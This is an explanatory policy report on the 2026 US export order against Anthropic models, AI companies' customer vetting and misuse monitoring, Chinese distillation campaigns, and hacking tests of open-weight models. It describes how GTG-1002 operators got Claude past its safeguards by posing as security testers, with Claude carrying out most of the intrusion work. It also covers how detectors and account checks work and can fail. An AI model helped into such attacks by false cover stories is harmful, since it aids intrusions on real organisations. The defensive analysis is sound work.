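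Sacks's explanation doesn't fit an order based on nationality very well, because an American criminal could use the same bypass as a foreign one. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That would fit better, but the report relies on a single source. Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order.

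Lutnick may simply have used the fastest power he had. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has no standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Export law offers a quick way to stop a transaction, but only one that involves a foreigner or a foreign destination.

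Under the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with officials on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as quoted by The Indian Express (2026). In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised government testers early access to models with important new national-security capabilities, and computing power for their research. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless requests more often.

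### Treating access as an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the government sends to notify a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those goods physically leave the country, whereas only text crosses the border when someone in Toronto sends a question to a model on an American server.

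Lutnick cited two legal authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that concern, but they know of no precedent for using section 744.22(b) to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

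Both authorities apply only if giving someone access to a model is an export. American law treats some events inside the country as exports. If a company in Texas shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer who works there, it makes a "deemed export" to China. The rule applies to the "release" of technology or source code (the instructions that programmers write), but a Fable 5 user sees neither the model's weights nor its code.

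Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using the model is probably not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count as a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The government could reply that access lets a rival distil the model. The essay answers that distillation resembles reconstructing source code, which the rules tolerate. That is a good argument about the wording of the rules, but the security problem remains, since Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers copy its models this way.

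Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so detailed instructions for a restricted hacking tool might qualify. Under this theory, Anthropic could try to comply by filtering out those answers. Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole, so a foreign user would have needed a licence even for harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe.

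The order departed from BIS's advice on cloud services. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had written that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. The later rule on rented computing also departs from this advice, but it at least concerns chips that have gone abroad. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

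### The unused control on model weights

The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came closer to the ordinary meaning of an export. It gave the weights of the most advanced closed models their own entry, 4E091, on the American control list. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a developer would have needed a licence to send weights to any country if the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials would normally have refused one.

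Under a control on weights, a Canadian could have kept using a model on an American server, because the weights would have stayed there. The developer would have needed to know where it stored the weights and which employees could copy them, and those employees would have been far fewer than its customers. But Rozenshtein warns that such a control would exclude foreign researchers at American companies, including some of the people who repair safeguards.

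Nobody ever had to comply with 4E091. It lapsed with the rest of the framework, which the November 2026 rule formally rescinded, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Lutnick used separate powers in June, so the government can still send another letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use a temporary category on the control list, with published technical limits, so that every developer would know which models concerned officials.

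### How a narrow order became a total one

Under the export regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. An American in Paris or a French engineer in Boston with a green card could therefore have used Fable 5, but the engineer's French colleague on a temporary work visa could not have. A user's internet address suggests their location, and a bank card suggests where they have an account, but neither shows their citizenship or immigration status.

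Anthropic also had no direct dealings with many of the people using its models. A business may have one contract and thousands of employees, and software companies build the models into products for their own customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in The National Law Review that a company might break the rules if its internal tools or automated agents passed requests from foreign staff to the models. Businesses that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper by University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026).

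Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic at risk. The company said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If it had checked 100 million of them and classified 99 per cent correctly, it would have made a million mistakes. Each time it let a foreigner through, it could have committed a violation. With penalties threatened and no time to prepare, shutting down was the only way to be sure of complying.

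The information needed for a narrower response would have depended on what the government feared. If it feared Chinese and Russian intelligence services, it could have restricted customers based in China or Russia or owned by companies there, though a front company could still have evaded the restriction. Anthropic would have needed to know where each business customer was headquartered and who ultimately owned it, and would also have needed login and payment records. BIS now expects chip sellers to collect similar information from foreign data centres.

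If the bypass was the main concern, a customer's purpose mattered more than their nationality. Anthropic could have limited sensitive cybersecurity work to customers whose identity and job it had checked, and kept Fable 5 running for everyone else. It already restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners. The limit would have worked only if Anthropic could block cybersecurity requests from other users, and it announced its improved filter more than two weeks after the order. Until then, it could perhaps have sent all requests involving code to an older model.

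An order that really depended on nationality would have required a record of each user's citizenship or residence status. Employers could have supplied much of this, because American companies already record whether new staff are citizens, permanent residents or other foreigners. They could have certified which accounts belonged to permitted users without sending Anthropic anyone's passport. Members of the public would have had to prove their status individually, which is a lot to ask of people who use the models for everyday tasks. Either process would have taken weeks.

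The exemption of 26 June avoided most of this work because officials approved whole organisations, so nobody had to separate American from foreign staff. This was feasible for Mythos 5 because it had few users and Anthropic already knew who they were. As a result, some customers regained Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, before the public regained the safer version.

None of the published settlement terms requires Anthropic to check its users' nationality, so a similar order could cause another worldwide shutdown. Such checks would still miss many of the most dangerous users. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used ordinary commercial accounts in a 2025 espionage campaign.

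### Encryption and intrusion software

The United States has had trouble controlling software exports before. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition but let companies export weaker versions. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit encryption keys, while most foreign users got 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key by trial and error in eight days.

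Foreigners could get strong encryption despite the export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but dropped the case in 1996. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that academic publications and open-source software spread the knowledge abroad while industry pressed for change. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

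The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 it extended those controls to tools for creating and operating "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to steal data or take control. The members were mainly concerned about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, but security researchers use similar tools to find and report flaws.

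When BIS proposed an American version of the Wassenaar rule in 2015, researchers and software companies objected that they might need a licence to warn a foreign colleague about a flaw. BIS reopened the negotiations, and in 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in 2022. It exempts most ordinary security work, but the exemption depends partly on who receives the tool and where they are.

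| Control | What needed a licence | What the supplier could do afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption rules, 1990s | Exports of strong encryption | Nothing about copies already abroad | Largely dismantled by 2000 |
| Intrusion-software entry, 2013 | Tools for creating or operating it | Stop updates and support | Narrowed in 2017 |
| Model-weights control, 2025 | Exports of the most advanced closed weights | Nothing about copies already abroad | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
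| Anthropic order, June 2026 | Any foreign person's access to two models | End access immediately | Lifted after 18 days |

The intrusion-software dispute is the closer precedent for what worried officials about Fable 5, because a request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from an attacker. Negotiators dealt with this by adding exceptions for legitimate work. Lutnick's first letter included no such exceptions, even for defenders in allied countries.

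A hosted model is much easier to control than PGP was, because customers never receive a copy and the developer can close their accounts. Zimmermann couldn't have withdrawn PGP from foreign users even if a court had ordered him to. But lawful users of a hosted model can also lose access suddenly, whereas the encryption rules left foreigners with worse browsers that kept working.

An access ban also becomes less useful once foreigners can get similarly capable models elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. About a month after the order, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model with open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls may eventually fail, but reply that they fail slowly and that a country shut out for months or years would suffer in the meantime.

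### What allied countries learned

European politicians reacted quickly. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) quotes Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, who compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), politicians as different as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over important AI systems. Many looked to the French developer Mistral, which was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $23.2 billion, about one-fortieth of Anthropic's.

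In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis rejects the idea that the United States deliberately used a "kill switch" against its allies. He accepts that the order may have been disproportionate but sees a cybersecurity concern behind it. He is probably right about the intention, since American customers lost access too. But a hospital or bank that depends on a model needs to plan for an interruption whether or not anyone intended to harm it.

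Woodward and Rogoyski argue more broadly that defenders will need advanced models because attackers increasingly use them. All fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from the United States and China, so other countries depend on those two for the best tools. If a supplier's government cuts off an ally, the ally's defenders lose these tools, while those attacking it may keep using stolen accounts or open models.

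They don't recommend that every country train its own frontier model. They cite Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a government that paid $200 million to match the leaders one year would need $700 million the next and about $2.5 billion the year after. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws at least 25 times as much.

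National AI projects also often depend on American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70 per cent of such projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds a data centre with imported chips may therefore come to depend on its chip suppliers instead.

Their alternative is to keep a weaker system in reserve. A government would store the weights of a good open model and run it in domestic data centres for essential services, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Important organisations would use at least two outside suppliers and regularly practise switching between them. If the best model became unavailable, they could keep working with some loss of quality. The plan seems affordable for many countries, although the largest open models need dozens of advanced chips to run.

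The June shutdown is limited evidence for the more alarming parts of the argument in Woodward and Rogoyski's draft paper, which has not been peer reviewed. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models or those of its competitors. The paper describes businesses whose work stopped, but no cyberattack that the missing models would have prevented. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one case. They also acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, so they advise poorer countries to fix those first.

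They also answer the objection that the order was a one-off by arguing that governments tend to reuse powers they have already tried. The White House's request to OpenAI two weeks later somewhat supports this. They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe, despite being an ally, built its own system, Galileo. But a navigation system remains useful for many years, while a national AI model would need expensive replacements to keep up. More countries may therefore choose an existing foreign alternative than build their own.

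That would make it harder for the United States to control the spread of AI, since nobody can cut off a customer who has downloaded Chinese weights. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers, but politicians' statements in the weeks after a shutdown are weak evidence of what their countries will buy. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski think allies should ask Washington for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions before the next order. Such guarantees would limit American officials' freedom to act overnight.

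## How AI companies vet and monitor their customers

Anthropic and OpenAI ask customers for identity documents if they want sensitive capabilities or their activity looks suspicious, and both companies use software to look for signs of misuse. However, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality when the export order arrived in June 2026. The companies' checks also don't cover people who run downloaded weights on their own computers.

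### Identity checks and vetted access

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some organisations that use its models through the API to verify their identity. Someone at the organisation submits a government identity document and a selfie, and a contractor, Persona, compares the two. According to Biometric Update, each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so one person can't quickly register dozens. OpenAI may also ask ordinary users for identification, and its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company makes no exceptions.

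OpenAI asks organisations why they want access to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, because identity documents don't show why someone wants to find software flaws. The programme started in February 2026 and is now called Daybreak. Organisations must describe their planned work and declare that the description is true. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* allows customers to use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. They may not share or resell their access without permission, and must report suspected misuse. OpenAI can end their access whenever it considers this necessary, without a refund.

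OpenAI's Daybreak has had two levels since August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the filters that block many cybersecurity requests from ordinary users. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer of these requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as ways to get around a login. The ordinary version of Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, Sol with Blue access 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 per cent. OpenAI built the test to measure refusals, so the difference is probably much smaller in everyday security work. But an attacker who got through the vetting for Red would gain a far more useful tool.

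OpenAI also approves security companies, such as Accenture and CrowdStrike, to use the models on behalf of their own clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the client receives the results but not direct access to the model. These companies often know a client's systems well, which helps them judge whether a request makes sense. But OpenAI has to rely on them to know the client.

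Anthropic gives its Mythos models only to chosen partners. They use Claude Mythos Preview for cyber defence through Project Glasswing, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports no malicious cyber activity on these models. That is encouraging, but a few carefully chosen users would produce few cases anyway, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

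Even a thoroughly vetted customer can lose control of an account. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an API key, the code that lets a customer's software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak members to sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, and gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to get one. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't necessarily protect an API key stored on a company's server.

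### Reviewing what customers do

Companies review requests mainly with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a forbidden purpose. Anthropic also examines metadata, such as internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. Its investigators follow up on alerts and tips, try to identify who controls an account, and ban the account if they find misuse. They often share their findings with governments and other AI companies. If an account seems to be reselling access or operating from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, the company can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who fails to provide it.

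Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts for which it had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques, so the number doesn't show how common such misuse is. It also doesn't show how many harmless accounts the company banned by mistake.

Classifiers have trouble when each request looks harmless on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These personas chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. The studio committed fraud by telling users that everyone on the apps was human, but the conversations didn't show that users had been told this.

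One researcher used Anthropic's Claude to design molecules based on animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs, but the same methods could produce toxins. Anthropic's biological filter allowed most of the work because the company had built it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent in such specialised work, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

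### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. It called the group GTG-1002 and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

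The operators had built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. To overcome Claude's training against harmful behaviour, the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. Real testers perform many of the same tasks.

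The sustained activity eventually triggered an alert. At its peak, the group's software sent several requests a second, far more than a person could type. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations. Anthropic didn't publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers worked unnoticed. It also gave no details of how they had registered their accounts, and it could see only their use of Claude. Woodward and Rogoyski cite independent analysts who found the group's tools unsophisticated and largely open source, which suggests that less capable groups could copy the method.

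Asking customers about their purpose would probably have helped more than checking their passports. A firm that tests a bank's security has the bank's permission. If Anthropic had required proof of permission, the operators would have had to forge it for about 30 organisations, any of which could have exposed the forgery if Anthropic had asked. OpenAI requires Daybreak users to have such permission. Under its terms, it relies largely on the customer's own declaration, though it can ask for documents.

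### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when hostile customers are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company has a million accounts and 100 of them are hostile. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others:

true alerts = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

The company therefore has about 5,100 alerts, and fewer than 2 per cent of them concern hostile accounts. If it banned every flagged account, it would lose more than 50 honest customers for each attacker it stopped.

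Now suppose the company asks the owner of every flagged account to prove their identity or explain their work. If 90 per cent of the hostile users fail this check and 5 per cent of the honest ones do, the numbers change a good deal:

| Stage | Hostile accounts | Honest accounts | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
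| Also fail the second check | 86 | 250 | 26% |

An investigator could feasibly review the remaining 336 accounts one by one. The company still misses 14 hostile accounts, five because the detector didn't flag them and about nine because their owners passed the second check. If it had asked all one million customers to prove their identity, about 50,000 honest people would have failed at the same error rate.

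The second check helps this much only if its errors differ from the detector's. An independent security researcher who works with attack software from a rented server abroad might trigger the detector and also struggle to document an employer. Such cases would make honest people fail the second check more often than the example assumes. Skilled attackers would also fail it less often. If half of them had convincing false papers, about 48 hostile accounts and 250 honest ones would remain, and the hostile share would fall to 16 per cent.

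Tracing connections between accounts can help more than adding another check on each one. If all 100 hostile accounts in the example belonged to one network and used the same few payment cards, an investigator who confirmed that two or three were hostile could use the cards to find most of the others, including those the detector missed.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Anthropic relied on such connections when it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce over several weeks. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000, or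 less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three.

Viewed together, the accounts stood out because hundreds of them sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at skills such as coding or reasoning. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it used metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. It matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and matched MiniMax's requests to the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Other companies confirmed some of these findings from activity on their own services.

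Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers allegedly went through services that resell access. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. OpenAI made similar accusations that month. It told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models and had disguised their access through intermediaries, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

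The accused companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has since rejected the American claims about distillation and threatened countermeasures if the United States used those claims to hold back Chinese AI. China's denial is general and doesn't address the detailed allegations, but most of the evidence for them comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and supports tighter chip controls.

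Bans didn't end the campaigns. In September 2026 Anthropic reported further distillation by seven Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
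| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total given |

Some of the increase may reflect better detection. The exchanges also served different purposes. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, passed off the answers as coming from their own models, and saved at least some of this material for training. Alibaba allegedly used a group of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly switched to a second group when Anthropic banned the first.

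In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly supported the main accusation. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. But they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it can't have contributed to the original R1, which came out that January, though it might have been used for later versions.

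Nobody has shown publicly how much the distillation helped. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said the company couldn't quantify them precisely. The evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models on a large scale is considerably stronger than the evidence that their success depends on distillation.

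The agencies advise AI companies to share information with each other and to watch for accounts that use far more than a subscription normally would, or that reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. If a company did this on the first alert, it could do real harm, because most of the people flagged might be honest customers. These customers may rely on the altered answers without realizing they are slightly worse, whereas they would notice a ban and could complain.

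Account checks also can't stop developers from buying saved conversations. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic has tried to make such records less valuable by showing users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text.

### Legal action against the distillers

The Just Security article argues that bans alone won't deter distillation, because a banned developer keeps what it has collected and can open new accounts. It recommends that the US government start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with a presumption that BIS would refuse licences to supply them. The president could then use emergency powers to sanction individual researchers and the resellers who provided accounts, and to bar American cloud companies from renting computing power to the developers for training. If the developers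 continued, the government would freeze their assets and forbid Americans to deal with them.

Zhipu's case suggests the Entity List may not be enough. BIS put the company on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude in June and July 2026. The article acknowledges that Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed, and that the list doesn't stop them from using computing power abroad through intermediaries. Full sanctions would be broader, but China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers struggle to replace.

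A witness before Congress in 2025 proposed making it a crime to distil a model intentionally in breach of its terms of service. Prosecutors might already be able to use laws on trade secrets or unauthorised computer access. Neither the new law nor the existing ones would help much against suspects who stay in China.

American developers also face accusations of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on text scraped from the internet and, in some cases, on pirated books. Tom's Hardware adds that an American company, Thinking Machines, reportedly used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data. Those practices may weaken the developers' moral claim to their models' answers, but they don't justify using false identities or stolen payment cards. A law against fraudulent access would therefore probably be easier to defend than one against distillation itself.

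### Privacy and commercial secrecy

To detect misuse, an AI company has to see and keep records of how people use its models. Some businesses handle medical records or secret product plans, so they arrange for the company not to keep their requests. Anthropic says researchers linked to hostile states have abused such arrangements, and argues that it needs to keep some data to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. A hospital might then have to choose between a better model and stricter confidentiality.

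The distillation investigation shows some of what a company can see. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Moonshot passed the request to Claude. Other forwarded requests contained working passwords for major Chinese companies. These users thought they were dealing only with a Chinese supplier and had no agreement with Anthropic.

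Anthropic regards what it learns from monitoring customers as useful for defence, because it can reveal dangerous research that governments don't know about. That is a serious argument, but the same access could expose a journalist's sources or a competitor's strategy. Anthropic publishes reports on government requests for user data. It also passes information about threats to the authorities on its own initiative, and customers have to trust its judgement about what counts as a threat.

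Identity checks create another store of sensitive data. *We need to talk about org verification*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, objects that Persona could keep face scans for up to three years and that OpenAI could retrieve copies of identity documents from it. This is one customer's reading of Persona's documentation. A contractor such as Persona could reduce the risk by deleting the documents soon after the check and keeping only the result, but this would make later investigations harder.

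### Who gets shut out, and who checks the company

Regional bans exclude many people who mean no harm. Anthropic refuses commercial access to customers in China and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned one researcher, who was studying venoms, for evading its regional restrictions rather than for making a weapon. Anthropic can reply that some of this research could also help a weapons programme, and that it is hard to tell which when people hide their location, though the ban gives them a reason to hide it.

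Legitimate applicants elsewhere can have trouble too. Alenezi wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, that the checks on his national ID and passport kept failing, although he was a certified researcher who looked for flaws only with permission. Another applicant passed Persona's identity check but was refused access, and said support staff couldn't find out why. Forum complaints don't show how often this happens. Applicants who fail OpenAI's requirements can keep ordinary access, but ordinary models refuse much of the work these applicants wanted to do.

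OpenAI has also tried to widen access through subsidies. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) describes $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, mainly for defenders with few resources, such as water companies, local governments and community banks. The subsidies address the complaint that only rich organisations can afford the best defence, but they don't help people whose passports the identity-checking software keeps rejecting.

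A deeper objection is that private companies decide who may use some of the most powerful security tools, and OpenAI's terms let it withdraw them at its sole discretion. Suppliers can usually choose their customers, and a government can make worse decisions, as the June export order arguably showed. But when few suppliers have comparable tools, a refused customer has few alternatives. A ban on a Chinese developer may protect an American company's sales as well as national security. Published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the company would make it easier to tell whether a refusal was justified.

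Outsiders can check very little of what the companies report. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists web domains and internet addresses for some of the operations, which other security teams can compare with their own records. Its report on GTG-1002 contained no such list. Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since publishing them could expose customers or teach attackers how to avoid detection. An independent auditor could examine the records in confidence, including a random sample of accounts that never triggered an alert. Without such a sample, a company can only guess how many hostile customers it missed.

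## Open and stolen model weights

Export licences, site visits and account bans all depend on a supplier who can refuse a customer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no supplier can refuse. A thief who copies weights from a developer's servers doesn't need a supplier's consent either.

Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirms that it has since done so on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

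Moonshot had a commercial reason to release K3's weights. Within days of the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had outgrown its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Other companies can now run the model on their own chips, under a licence that TechInformed describes as custom.

Few people could run K3 at home. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, as large models often are, its weights take up 1,400 GB. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so holding the model takes at least 18 of them, and in practice probably three eight-chip servers. Those 24 chips would have cost about $750,000 to buy in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3, renting them would cost $48 an hour, or about $8,000 a week, which a criminal group could afford.

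### What the tests of Kimi K3 found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills and published their results on 23 July. CAISI (2026) calls the assessment preliminary. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page programs in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for each stage it completes, from reaching the flawed code and crashing the program to running any instructions the attacker likes (arbitrary code execution).

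K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model for this work. It was good at the early stages of an attack but didn't reach the final stage, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models reached it on 20 of them on average.

The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had done so six and seven times.

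Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A model that succeeded 30 per cent of the time would have about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. The network was easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it, alarms had no consequences and the testers had given the model initial access. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

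The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so a criminal with an ordinary account would probably get less help from them than the testers did. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. K3 may therefore be more useful than the stronger American models to someone whom OpenAI or Anthropic would refuse.

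K3's overall cyber score is also less certain than the other models' scores, because the testers based it on ExploitBench alone. Woodward and Rogoyski repeat both cautions but still conclude that automated attacks on weakly defended networks are no longer confined to a few closed models. One success in ten attempts supports that, because retrying is cheap. AISI estimates that a full run on the network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, ten attempts would cost about $460, though on a real network nine failures might alert the owner.

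### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the best open one and counting the time between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On a simulated network, it matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

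Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for general ability, based on an index that combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* applies a similar index to hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the most recent estimate, for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Source | Date | Ability measured | Lag |
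|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
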